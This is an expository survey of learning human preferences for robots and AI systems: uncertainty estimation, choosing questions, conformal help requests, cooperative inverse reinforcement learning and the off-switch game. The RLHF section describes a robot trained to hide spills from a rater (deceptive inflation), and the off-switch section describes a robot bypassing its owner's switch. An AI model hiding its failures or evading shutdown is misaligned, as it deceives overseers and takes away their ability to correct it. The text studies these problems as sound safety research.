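The standard models also assume that people already know how to get what they want. An owner with a new desk might try several routes before settling on one, and the early attempts would mislead a robot that treated them as considered choices. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied what an observer who sees only a person's choices can infer when that person sees the reward for each choice and improves over time.

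The first case studied is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. In a task that repeats a single decision, an observer can predict that the learner's last choice is the best one. The observer's total loss is then at most 1 point more than the learner's, because the observer has nothing to copy for the first prediction. But the observer can't count on learning how good the other options are. For any method of prediction, there is some no-regret learner for whom the average error in the estimated rewards never shrinks.

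The second kind of learner gradually discovers the true rewards but keeps choosing with Boltzmann noise. It makes more mistakes than the first kind, so its choices reveal more. It continues to choose poor options at rates that depend on how poor they are, so an observer who knows $\beta$ can estimate their values by counting how often it chooses each one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method recovers the rewards up to a constant, but they leave some stronger guarantees about the resulting policies as conjectures.

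Chan, Critch and Dragan showed in 2021 that irrationality can make inference easier if the robot has the right model of it. A perfectly rational owner takes the long route every time, whether it is better by 1 point or by 3. A Boltzmann-rational owner with $\beta = 1$ takes it 73% of the time when it is better by 1 point and 95% when it is better by 3. The robot can therefore infer the strength of the preference from how often the owner chooses that route. But Schwarzer and colleagues report that the same study, like an earlier one, found that various wrong models of people can lead to dramatically wrong inferred rewards.

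### People who overlook something

People can also know what they want but fail to pay attention to it, like the user in Merker and colleagues' mug example. In the earlier laptop example, a single trip by the short route lowered the probability that the owner cares about the laptop from 0.50 to 0.06. If owners instead notice the laptop on only 40% of trips and otherwise pick a route at random, an owner who cares takes the short route 32% of the time and one who doesn't takes it 59% of the time. The same trip then lowers the probability only to 0.35.

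The robot can't learn the 40% from these trips alone, because an owner who always notices the laptop but prefers the long route by only 0.76 points, instead of 3, would also take the short route 32% of the time. Weak preference and poor attention produce the same record, which is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. To tell the two apart, the robot needs other evidence, such as where the owner was looking or what they chose when someone pointed out the laptop.

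### Raters who see only part of the behaviour

Someone who rates a robot's work may miss part of what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback when raters judge behaviour by what they believe happened. They prove that under some conditions training always produces policies that make their performance look better than it is (deceptive inflation), go to excessive lengths to make a good impression (overjustification), or do both.

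Suppose the owner rates each delivery only from a photograph of the desk. A clean delivery is worth 10 points to them and a spill −20. After a spill, the robot can wipe up the visible coffee, but some has already run into the keyboard. If the owner believes that 95% of photographs of a tidy desk show clean deliveries, they will rate each delivery with a tidy desk at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. A hidden spill therefore scores 28.5 points more than a visible one, so training rewards the robot for hiding spills, a behaviour known as deceptive inflation.

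Now suppose the robot can instead deliver slowly in full view of a camera, which proves that nothing spilled but wastes time worth 1 point. The owner rates this delivery 9, up from 8.5, even though a clean delivery without the display would have been worth 10. Training then favours the display, which is a case of overjustification.

A designer who knows what the owner can see may be able to correct for it. Lang and colleagues show that in some cases the ratings then determine the value of every course of events, up to a constant. In other realistic cases the ambiguity remains. A rating of 8.5 for tidy photographs fits values of 10 for a clean delivery and −20 for a hidden spill, but also 9 and −1. If the two events always produce the same photograph, the designer cannot learn how much the owner minds a hidden spill by collecting more ratings of photographs.

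### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods infer a fixed reward from a person's behaviour. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues objected that preferences change, and that an AI system can change them. After a year with a robot that always avoids the laptop, an owner might come to find any cup near it alarming. If the robot aims to satisfy whatever preferences its owner ends up with, it has a reason to make them easier to satisfy. But if it sticks to the preferences the owner started with, it will ignore changes of mind that the owner is glad to have made.

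Behaviour alone often can't show whether a preference has changed. An owner who takes the short route for 50 trips and the long route for the next 50 may have started to care about the laptop, or may have cared all along and only then learned that coffee would ruin it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the second explanation, because their model keeps the learner's true reward fixed.

One reply is to define harmful influence and forbid it. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system may be manipulating people if it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by their own reward function. That would include a robot that exploited a person's weaknesses. But to apply this definition, we need to know the person's reward function and planner, and we can't infer those from behaviour without further assumptions. The reward function must also be stable, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite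 evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Treating a person's preferences as fixed is probably accurate enough for a single delivery. The objection matters more for a system that spends years with someone or influences what they read.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, also writing in 2024, argued that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. In their view, a system should meet standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A standard for household robots might forbid carrying open drinks over electronics. The robot would then avoid the laptop without having to infer whether this owner cares about it, and it would not learn to take the short route from owners who did so themselves.

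Standards of this kind don't specify how full this owner likes the cup or whether they want to be woken when the coffee arrives, so the robot still has to learn some preferences. People also have to negotiate the standards, and what they say in a negotiation may be as hard to interpret as what they do at a desk.

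## Measuring uncertainty about preferences and choosing what to ask

In the earlier example, the robot watched its owner carry one cup around the laptop and then assigned a probability of 0.78 to the owner caring about the laptop. If it kept only the most probable reward, it would treat the matter as settled and have no reason to ask. To choose a useful question, it also has to keep the less likely candidate rewards and track their probabilities.

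### Keeping a range of candidates

With only a few weights to learn, a robot can track the exact probability of every candidate reward function. If each of four weights can take ten values, there are 10,000 candidates, and the robot can update all their probabilities with Bayes' rule after each answer. But every extra weight multiplies the number of candidates by ten, so researchers approximate the probabilities when the reward model is a neural network. Even the fairly small networks used in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) had 4,096 weights between their two hidden layers alone.

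An ensemble uses a handful of trained reward models as the candidates. The average of their scores is used as the reward, and the standard deviation is used as the measure of uncertainty. To save computation, engineers often share one language model among all the members and train only a small network, called a head, for each. Dropout is a substitute that needs less computation. It switches off random parts of a single network and treats each resulting pattern as a member.

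An ensemble of reward models can appear uncertain even when its members agree, because only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose one member scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 11 and 10. They make identical predictions about which answer people will prefer, yet the standard deviation of each answer's scores is about 7. *RewardUQ* prevents this false uncertainty by adding a penalty that keeps each member's scores centred on zero.

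The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, describe it as fitting a bell curve around the most probable weights. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change to the weights would make the recorded answers much less probable. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the spread of the bell curve is the inverse of

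$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference in features between the two options in comparison $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the person's choice, and $\lambda$ sets how certain the robot was at the start.

Suppose the robot is learning one weight, for distance from the laptop, and $\lambda = 1$, so the weight's initial standard deviation is 1. The owner then compares 12 pairs of routes. The routes in each pair differ by one unit in distance from the laptop, and the robot gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. Each comparison adds 0.25 to $H$, which rises from 1 to 4, so the standard deviation falls to $1/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.5. If the routes in each pair were equally far from the laptop, the standard deviation would stay at 1.

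For a network, $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so its size grows with the square of the number of weights. Cercola and colleagues avoid this by applying the method only to the final layer, which has about 512 weights. A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't represent a belief that the owner either minds a great deal or doesn't mind at all.

Zhou and Biyik's method, Preference EKF, looks for a small set of directions in which the network's weights usefully vary. It works in four steps:

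1. Train the network on eight comparisons and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. Find the 200 main directions in which the snapshots differ.
3. Describe any candidate network by 200 numbers $z$, with weights $\theta = Az + \theta_*$, where $A$ holds the directions and $\theta_*$ is the last snapshot.
4. Keep a bell curve over $z$ and update it after each answer.

The update uses the extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that roboticists have long used to track hidden quantities from noisy measurements. It moves the centre of the bell curve by

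$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y - \hat{y}),$$

where $y$ is the person's answer, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability of that answer, and the gain $K$ is larger when the robot is less sure of the weights that the answer bears on. The filter never has to go back to earlier answers, so it is fast. In Zhou and Biyik's tests it took 12 minutes, while a Laplace approximation over the whole network took 355 and a random walk through the final layer's weights took 780. But its performance was sensitive to the assumed noise levels, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models.

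### What mattered more than the method

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to measure uncertainty in reward models for language: an ensemble of 20 heads, an ensemble of eight sets of low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust the whole network), dropout with 20 patterns, and a Laplace approximation on a linear final layer. The researchers built them on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on Qwen3 versions with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Adapters and dropout need more compute, so the researchers tested those only up to 4 billion parameters. They trained each method on three sets of comparisons, of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000, and tested it on the original RewardBench.

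Each model gave every answer a score and an interval around it. The researchers count a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. If $T$ predictions are right and $F$ wrong, of which $T_c$ and $F_c$ are confident, the model's ranking score is

$$\frac{T_c}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{F_c}{F + 0.2T}.$$

The score rewards confidence in right predictions and penalises it in wrong ones, but it can favour a model that is confident about every prediction. A model that gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident about 40 of those and 4 of its errors, scores 0.37. If the same model were confident about everything, it would score 0.40, although its confidence would not help identify which predictions to trust. The researchers limited this problem by first ruling out settings with high calibration error.

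The Laplace approximation did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on the smallest training set. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that leave the language model fixed and train only the last part did much better on a model that had already been trained as a reward model. On an ordinary Qwen3 model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the rest of the network. Larger models also scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the researchers attribute to growing overconfidence. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies, which started from ordinary models, could have improved their results by choosing a different starting model.

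The four methods differed little in calibration. At 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all had an expected calibration error below 0.1, but at 32 billion, the intervals from the ensemble of heads became much less reliable. The comparison covered only the quality of the estimates, so it doesn't show which method would choose the best questions or train the best policy.

### The information in an answer

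A question is informative if the robot doesn't know what the answer will be but would know if it knew the owner's preference. The expected information gain is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy that would remain, on average, once the preference $\theta$ is known:

$$\text{gain}(q) = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[H(\text{answer} \mid \theta)\bigr].$$

This is the earlier measure of ensemble disagreement, with each candidate weighted by its probability. When there are too many candidate reward models to list, Zhou and Biyik average over a sample of them.

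Suppose the robot shows its owner both routes past the laptop and asks whether they would take the long one. An owner who cares says yes with probability 0.95, and one who doesn't with probability 0.27. The robot gives 0.78 to the first kind of owner, so it expects a yes with probability

$$0.78 \times 0.95 + 0.22 \times 0.27 = 0.80,$$

which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If it knew the preference, the remaining entropy would be 0.29 bits for an owner who cares and 0.84 for one who doesn't, or 0.41 on average. The gain is 0.72 − 0.41, or about 0.31 bits. The robot's uncertainty about the owner is 0.76 bits, so it expects one answer to remove about two fifths of it. An answer would change the 0.78 just as watching a second trip did, to 0.93 for a yes (the long route) and 0.19 for a no (the short one).

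| Question | Yes if the owner cares | Yes if not | Entropy of the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you take the long route past the laptop? | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.72 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Of two equally good routes over a bare desk, would you take the left one? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Should the cup stay upright? | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0 |
| Do you mind cups near the laptop? (always answered correctly) | 1 | 0 | 0.76 bits | 0.76 bits |

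Two simpler rules can go wrong here. One picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict, which in this table is the pointless one about the bare desk. The other picks the question on which the candidate rewards most often predict different answers. It would treat the first question the same as one with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, from which the robot would learn almost nothing.

The gain also depends on how reliable the robot assumes its owner is. With $\beta = 0.1$ instead of 1, both kinds of owner would give nearly the same answers, and the gain from the laptop question falls from 0.31 bits to 0.005. Even a perfectly reliable yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so identifying one of 1,000 equally likely preferences takes about ten answers at best. The robot will always calculate zero gain for a question about a feature missing from its list. The gain also doesn't measure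 whether a question is worth the owner's time.

### Chosen questions against random ones

Zhou and Biyik tested question selection on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, mazes and a robot hand twirling a pen. For each task, the system could ask 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs of short clips. A program answered according to a hidden reward and chose the worse clip 5 to 15% of the time. The researchers compared questions chosen by information gain with random ones by measuring how well each reward model predicted held-out answers over the whole run.

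| Method | Average advantage of chosen questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | Below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random walk through the final layer | 0.03 | Below 0.001 |
| Preference EKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions helped the ensemble most. Preference EKF, the best method overall, did about as well with random questions as with chosen ones. With chosen questions, it beat the ensemble by 0.05 on the same measure, which implies that even with random questions it was about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen questions. In these tasks, then, a better way of learning from the answers could make up for asking random questions.

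The rule for choosing questions mattered too. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with either of the two simpler rules, neither Preference EKF nor the random walk did better than it had with random questions. According to Cercola and colleagues, choosing comparisons by disagreement made results worse on some tasks in 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues.

Cercola and colleagues tested a different rule on a small language model with 70 million parameters. The rule draws one reward function from the bell curve and takes the answer that this function ranks highest. It then picks a rival, which can be another strong answer, the answer whose chance of winning is most uncertain, or a compromise between the two. When the rule gave strength and uncertainty equal weight, the reward model correctly predicted 59.7% of choices after 1,400 comparisons, compared with 56.1% for random selection.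 In a run of 3,500 comparisons, the best version of the rule reached 63.5% and random selection 54.9%.

These results can't support a precise figure for how much data is saved by choosing comparisons. The 1,400 chosen comparisons did better than 3,500 random ones, a nominal saving of at least 60%, but the larger experiment was a single run on a different test set, and random selection did no better there with two and a half times as much data. The best version in that run also selected only for strong rivals. The version that selected only for uncertain rivals reached 58.7%, so most of the advantage over random selection came from something other than selecting for uncertainty about the rival.

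The same paper reports that its method needed 200 fewer comparisons than a competing method on a mathematical optimisation problem with five variables. The competing method also chose its questions and used a different kind of reward model, so the difference can't be attributed to question selection alone.

Simulated raters supplied the answers, so these figures don't measure how many answers the methods would save with real people. Cercola and colleagues used another reward model in place of human raters. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of human annotators, none of the methods predicted those answers well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the annotators' preferences, which a method designed to learn one person's reward can't represent.

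### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

A robot can also ask for a demonstration and say what it should focus on. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this to find features that a person may have neglected in the coffee-cup task described at the start. Their method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations instead of calculating information gain. If the owner keeps the cup within a few degrees of upright every time but passes the laptop at distances from 10 to 50 cm, they were probably paying attention to the cup's angle but not to its distance from the laptop.

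A variation that is large for one feature may be small for another, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who do or don't attend to each feature. The robot compares the variation in the person's demonstrations with these simulations and uses Bayes' rule to find the set of features that the person most probably neglected. Someone who doesn't care about a fork will also vary their distance from it, so a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain how to handle, such as the laptop, and asks for a demonstration that focuses on it.

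When the robot learns from the combined demonstrations, it gives each feature its own reliability $\beta_i$. For the laptop, it relies on the new demonstrations and largely discounts the old ones. For the other features, it does the reverse, because the person may have been less careful about them while concentrating on the laptop.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and then received up to five more. Asking about the features it had identified led to better rewards than asking about random ones. The benefit was small when the neglected feature was height above the table, because movements that did well on the other three features tended to do well on that one too.

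Twelve people then taught a physical robot arm, which requested demonstrations in three ways. It either asked without explanation, first showed the movement it rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance from a person and distance from the laptop. The researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best movements.

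Naming the feature improved the result by 0.021, while giving no explanation made it worse by 0.018 and showing a movement made it worse by 0.016. Both differences from the named-feature condition were statistically significant, but most of the benefit came from the separate reliabilities. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the separate reliabilities to all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. However, a robot can justify this weighting only if it knows what the person was concentrating on, and naming the feature gives it a reason to think it does. People who only watched the robot's movement often misidentified the problem.

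The study is an easier test than a real home would be. The robot always named the correct feature, so mistakes in detecting neglect couldn't affect the result. The researchers also told participants that all four features mattered, which excluded cases where an owner doesn't care about the laptop. Asking such an owner to focus on the laptop could be misleading, so Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether the feature matters at all.

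Participants could still misunderstand an explanation that named the correct feature. When told that the robot was unsure about distance to the laptop, some moved the cup as far away as they could, while others brought it closer to show a safe working distance. Explanations also didn't significantly reduce reported workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the robot's movement first, and two preferred no guidance. One of those who preferred seeing the movement said it felt easier to teach the robot by making the smallest possible change to an existing path.

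## Deciding whether to act, ask or stop

A robot with an estimate of its chance of success still needs a rule for using it. Suppose success is worth $G$ points to the owner, failure costs $L$ points and stopping is worth nothing. If the chance of success is $p$, acting is worth $pG-(1-p)L$ on average, which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If a robot gains 10 points for success and loses 20 for failure, it should act only when its chance of success is above two thirds. Multiplying both amounts by ten would not change this threshold, because it depends only on their ratio.

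A question gives the robot a third option. Let $q$ be the probability that the robot has guessed the preference correctly, $s$ its skill (the chance that it carries out the right plan properly) and $c$ the cost of asking. Then

$$\text{act} = qs(G+L)-L, \qquad \text{ask} = s(G+L)-L-c, \qquad \text{stop} = 0.$$

After watching one trip around the laptop, the robot estimated a 0.78 probability that the owner cares about it. Suppose the robot believes its skill is 0.9 and asking a question loses it 1 point. Suppose also that, unlike before, an owner who doesn't care about the laptop counts the slow detour as a failure.

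| Option | Value if skill is 0.9 | Value if skill is really 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the best guess | 1.1 | −8.3 |
| Ask, then act | 6 | −6 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

With a skill of 0.9, the robot should ask, because the question is worth 1 point until the robot is about 96% sure of the preference. But asking beats stopping only if skill is above $(L+c)/(G+L)$, or 0.7, however unsure the robot is about what the owner wants. A robot that believes its skill is 0.9 when it is actually 0.5 will ask a sensible question, get a helpful answer and still lose 6 points on average, because knowing what the owner wants doesn't improve its grip.

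The overconfidence of the coding agents described earlier would make them lose points here. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a success rate of 73%, but its actual rate was 35%. An agent with those figures would expect to gain 0.9 points per job by asking and going ahead, but would lose 10.5 on average.

The formulas assume that the owner's answer is always right, that a plan based on a wrong guess always fails, and that skill is independent of the preference. The last assumption can change the decision. Suppose the robot succeeds 60% of the time on the long route and 95% on the short one. Its average skill is 0.68, so by the formula asking is worth −0.7 points and stopping is better. But the robot could ask, stop if the owner wants the long route, and otherwise take the short one. That plan is worth about 0.9 points (0.22 × 8.5 − 1), because the robot also learns from the answer how likely it is to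 succeed.

### KnowNo and the request for help

Few owners could put a number on every failure. KnowNo, a system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robots That Ask For Help*, needs only a target success rate. Told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, it works as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
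2. The model reads the list as a multiple-choice question. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score, which avoids the penalty that token probabilities place on longer plans.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. Engineers collect $N$ past scenarios and label the right option in each. For scenario $i$, they calculate $\kappa_i$, which is 1 minus the model's score for the right option, so a large $\kappa_i$ means that the right option scored low. To allow a failure rate of $\epsilon$, they sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$,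 called $\hat q$. The robot keeps every option with a score of at least $1-\hat q$.

With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, $\hat q$ is the 341st smallest value. If $\hat q$ is 0.8, the robot keeps options that score at least 0.2, so it would ask about the bowls if plastic scored 0.55 and metal 0.30. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the old ones, its $\kappa$ is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the sorted list. The chance that it falls in the first 341 is therefore 341/401, just over 85%, which gives the guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores aren't calibrated. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the robot still chose acceptable plans at the target rate, but it asked for help 86% of the time.

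The standard argument fails for a task with several steps, because each action affects what the robot sees next. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences, using the lowest score that a correct option received in each one.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two physical robots. An arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, which the prompt only partly revealed, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen. The "simple rule" below takes options from the highest score down until their scores add up to a set level. The researchers tuned that level so that the rule planned as well as KnowNo.

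| Task and method | Acceptable plan | Task completed | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simple rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simple rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | Never |

Help roughly doubled the success rate in sorting, but the robot asked at least once in 92% of the trials. The kitchen results show the same limit as the worked example. The robot had an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, since a person's answer couldn't improve its grasp. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses, that it has an accurate description of the objects around it, and that people answer faithfully.

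### What the guarantee averages over

An 85% guarantee is an average over all requests, so the chance of success on a particular request can be much lower. Suppose 80% of a household's requests are clear, and the robot's set always contains the right plan for them. The other 20% are ambiguous, and the set contains the right plan for only a quarter of them. The average is 85%, but the robot usually fails on the ambiguous requests, where the owner most needs it to ask. If the household changes and half its requests become ambiguous, the average falls to 62.5%.

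The basic guarantee also holds only on average across the calibration sets that engineers might collect. Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold until 99% of possible calibration sets would reach the target. That doesn't help with distribution shift, since all those sets come from the old household. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the lost coverage by an amount that grows with the distance between the old and new distributions of the robot's errors. A change that doesn't affect the errors, such as starting farther from the obstacles, doesn't reduce coverage.

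The robot can also cause the shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating a system's safety margins changes how it behaves, which can shift the distribution of future errors and invalidate the guarantee used to set the margins. A home robot that learns from each request for help has the same problem.

### Separating unclear instructions from doubtful actions

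KnowNo's only response to uncertainty is to ask for help. Newer systems try to determine whether the uncertainty comes from the instruction or from the robot. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), for instance, separately estimates how clear and how familiar a task is.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) go further and give the robot a different response to each kind of uncertainty. Their system, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), samples ten possible movements from the robot's policy and predicts the result of each with a learned model of the world. One Gemini model describes these results in words. A second chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above", using a conformal threshold like KnowNo's. If a single movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person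 meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the arm and later trains on the correction.

The options describe what the robot's own policy would do, so the set reflects both skill and preference. UPS scores each option with the sum over preferences introduced at the start, using a language model to estimate how likely each intention is and how well the option fits it.

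Suppose a person says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten sampled movements use the right-hand hole. The model confidently picks the right-hand hole when asked directly. If it has to list the person's possible intentions first, it includes the possibility that the person is left-handed, in which case none of the ten movements would be correct.

In one experiment, a physical robot arm put a cup into one of two bins. An earlier steering method without calibration raised the success rate by 45 percentage points on clear instructions but only 15 on ambiguous ones. UPS added 15 more points on the ambiguous instructions by asking questions. There were 20 trials of each kind, so 15 points is three trials.

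Yuan and colleagues also measured the share of each attempt during which a person had to intervene.

| Task | UPS | Person watches and steps in | Robot calls when an ensemble disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block into a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut onto a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

The ensemble called for help too often because its members can disagree about how to move even when every option would work. The UPS figures count each question as one step of intervention, however long the person takes to answer, so they depend on answers taking little of the person's time. Training on the corrections raised success on ambiguous instructions by another 15 points in both physical tasks. This training also changed the policy, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate the threshold after each round.

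In a surgical setting, where a wrong guess does more harm, *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) tested a system on 60 ambiguous requests. The system inferred the missing information correctly in 35, failed to resolve 9 and flagged 16 as uncertain. It got about 80% of the 44 it did not flag right. By the threshold rule, that is good enough only if the harm from a failure is less than about four times the benefit of a success, which seems unlikely in an operating theatre.

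### Asking for help in the middle of a movement

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) produce motor commands without a written plan, so a robot controlled by one may have no list of options to show a person. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained small classifiers to decide at every step whether such a robot should call for help. The classifiers use several measures of uncertainty for each action token. They trained one classifier on an expert's judgement of each step and another only on whether the whole attempt succeeded, then compared both with an entropy threshold set by conformal prediction.

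| Trigger | Steps before first request, failed runs | Share of steps with a request, failed runs | Requests per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | 6.9 | 12% | 0.46 |
| Classifier, step labels | 5.6 | 47% | 0.71 |
| Classifier, outcome labels | 7.9 | 11% | 0.12 |

The classifier with step labels has a smaller advantage than its much better failure-detection results suggest, because later requests are unnecessary once a person responds to the first. Its first request came only about one step sooner than the conformal threshold's, a difference within the variation between test splits, and it interrupted successful runs more often. The classifier with outcome labels rarely interrupted successful runs, but its first request came latest in failed runs. As in the threshold rule, the best choice depends on how bad a failure is compared with an interruption.

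*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) uses one score to choose a movement and another to decide whether to pause. The first predicts how far each sampled movement departs from what an expert would do, and the robot takes the movement with the lowest score. The second measures how far the model's internal state is from its usual range during successful work, and the robot can pause if the distance is too large. Lyu and colleagues claim a conformal guarantee only for conditions like those in calibration. The guarantee applies to an individual sampled movement, so it may not hold for the movement the robot picks, which is selected for its low score.

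Without such additions, VLAs often carry on with tasks that make no sense. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight VLAs instructions with false premises, such as a request to move an object that wasn't there. Completion of the original goal fell by 17 to 56 percentage points, but in failed attempts the robots often still approached the original target, along a path similar to the one the same model took when it succeeded at a valid version of the task. Counting only completed tasks would therefore lead an evaluator to mistake these failures for decisions to stop. Telling the models to check the premises first didn't consistently help, and some then did worse on valid tasks.

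### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person and the robot as partners in a game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot's objective is always to maximize that reward, and it learns the person's preferences in order to do so. This avoids a problem with taking inverse reinforcement learning too literally, where a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning learns to get coffee for itself.

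The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach. In one example, a person makes two items, choosing any mixture of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.49$, a person acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. Making one of each is worth only 1.00, but a robot that expects this kind of teaching would then make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 points on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

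In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while someone acting alone would do so only when $\theta$ is exactly one half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach, even if those demonstrations are not the best way to do the task. A robot that assumes they are the best way may misread them. In simulated navigation across 500 reward functions, a robot using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning performed better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. A program produced both kinds of demonstration, so the result doesn't show how well people teach.

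Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simplify the computation by proving that the robot can act optimally using only the present state and its current probabilities for each preference, without remembering how it arrived at them. The problem is still hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games than before, including a cooking task in which the person sometimes waits because picking up an ingredient would mislead the robot. It described solving high-dimensional real-world problems as still far off.

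The best joint strategy also requires both partners to follow the same convention. If the robot expects teaching but the owner is making what they like, or the reverse, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion from the same two items.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would do better not to disable its off switch.

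The robot has an action in mind that is worth $U$ to the person, but it is uncertain about $U$. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person who knows $U$ and chooses rationally will allow the action when $U$ is positive and press the switch when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. The best the robot can do without the person is $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$, and

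$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The inequality holds because the person can choose separately in each case, while the robot has to choose once for all of them. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether $U$ is positive or negative.

Suppose the robot never spills, and its plan is worth 10 points with probability 0.78 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 7.8 − 4.4 = 3.4 points. Waiting is worth 7.8, because the owner blocks the plan whenever it would do harm. The robot gains 4.4 points by leaving the switch in place.

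The gain depends on the person's choice carrying information about $U$. The robot would have no reason to wait for lightning that was as likely to switch it off before a good action as before a bad one. The theorem assumes a robot that already aims to maximise the person's reward and tracks its own uncertainty. It doesn't show that any particular training method produces such a robot.

### Human error and wrong priors

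Owners sometimes press the wrong button. If an owner does so with probability $e$, regardless of the stakes, waiting is worth $7.8(1-e) - 4.4e$ in the cup example, which is more than 3.4 only when $e$ is below 36%. If the robot were 99% sure that its plan was good, it would wait only for an owner who erred less than 2% of the time. A robot that was completely sure would bypass any owner who might stop a plan it considered good.

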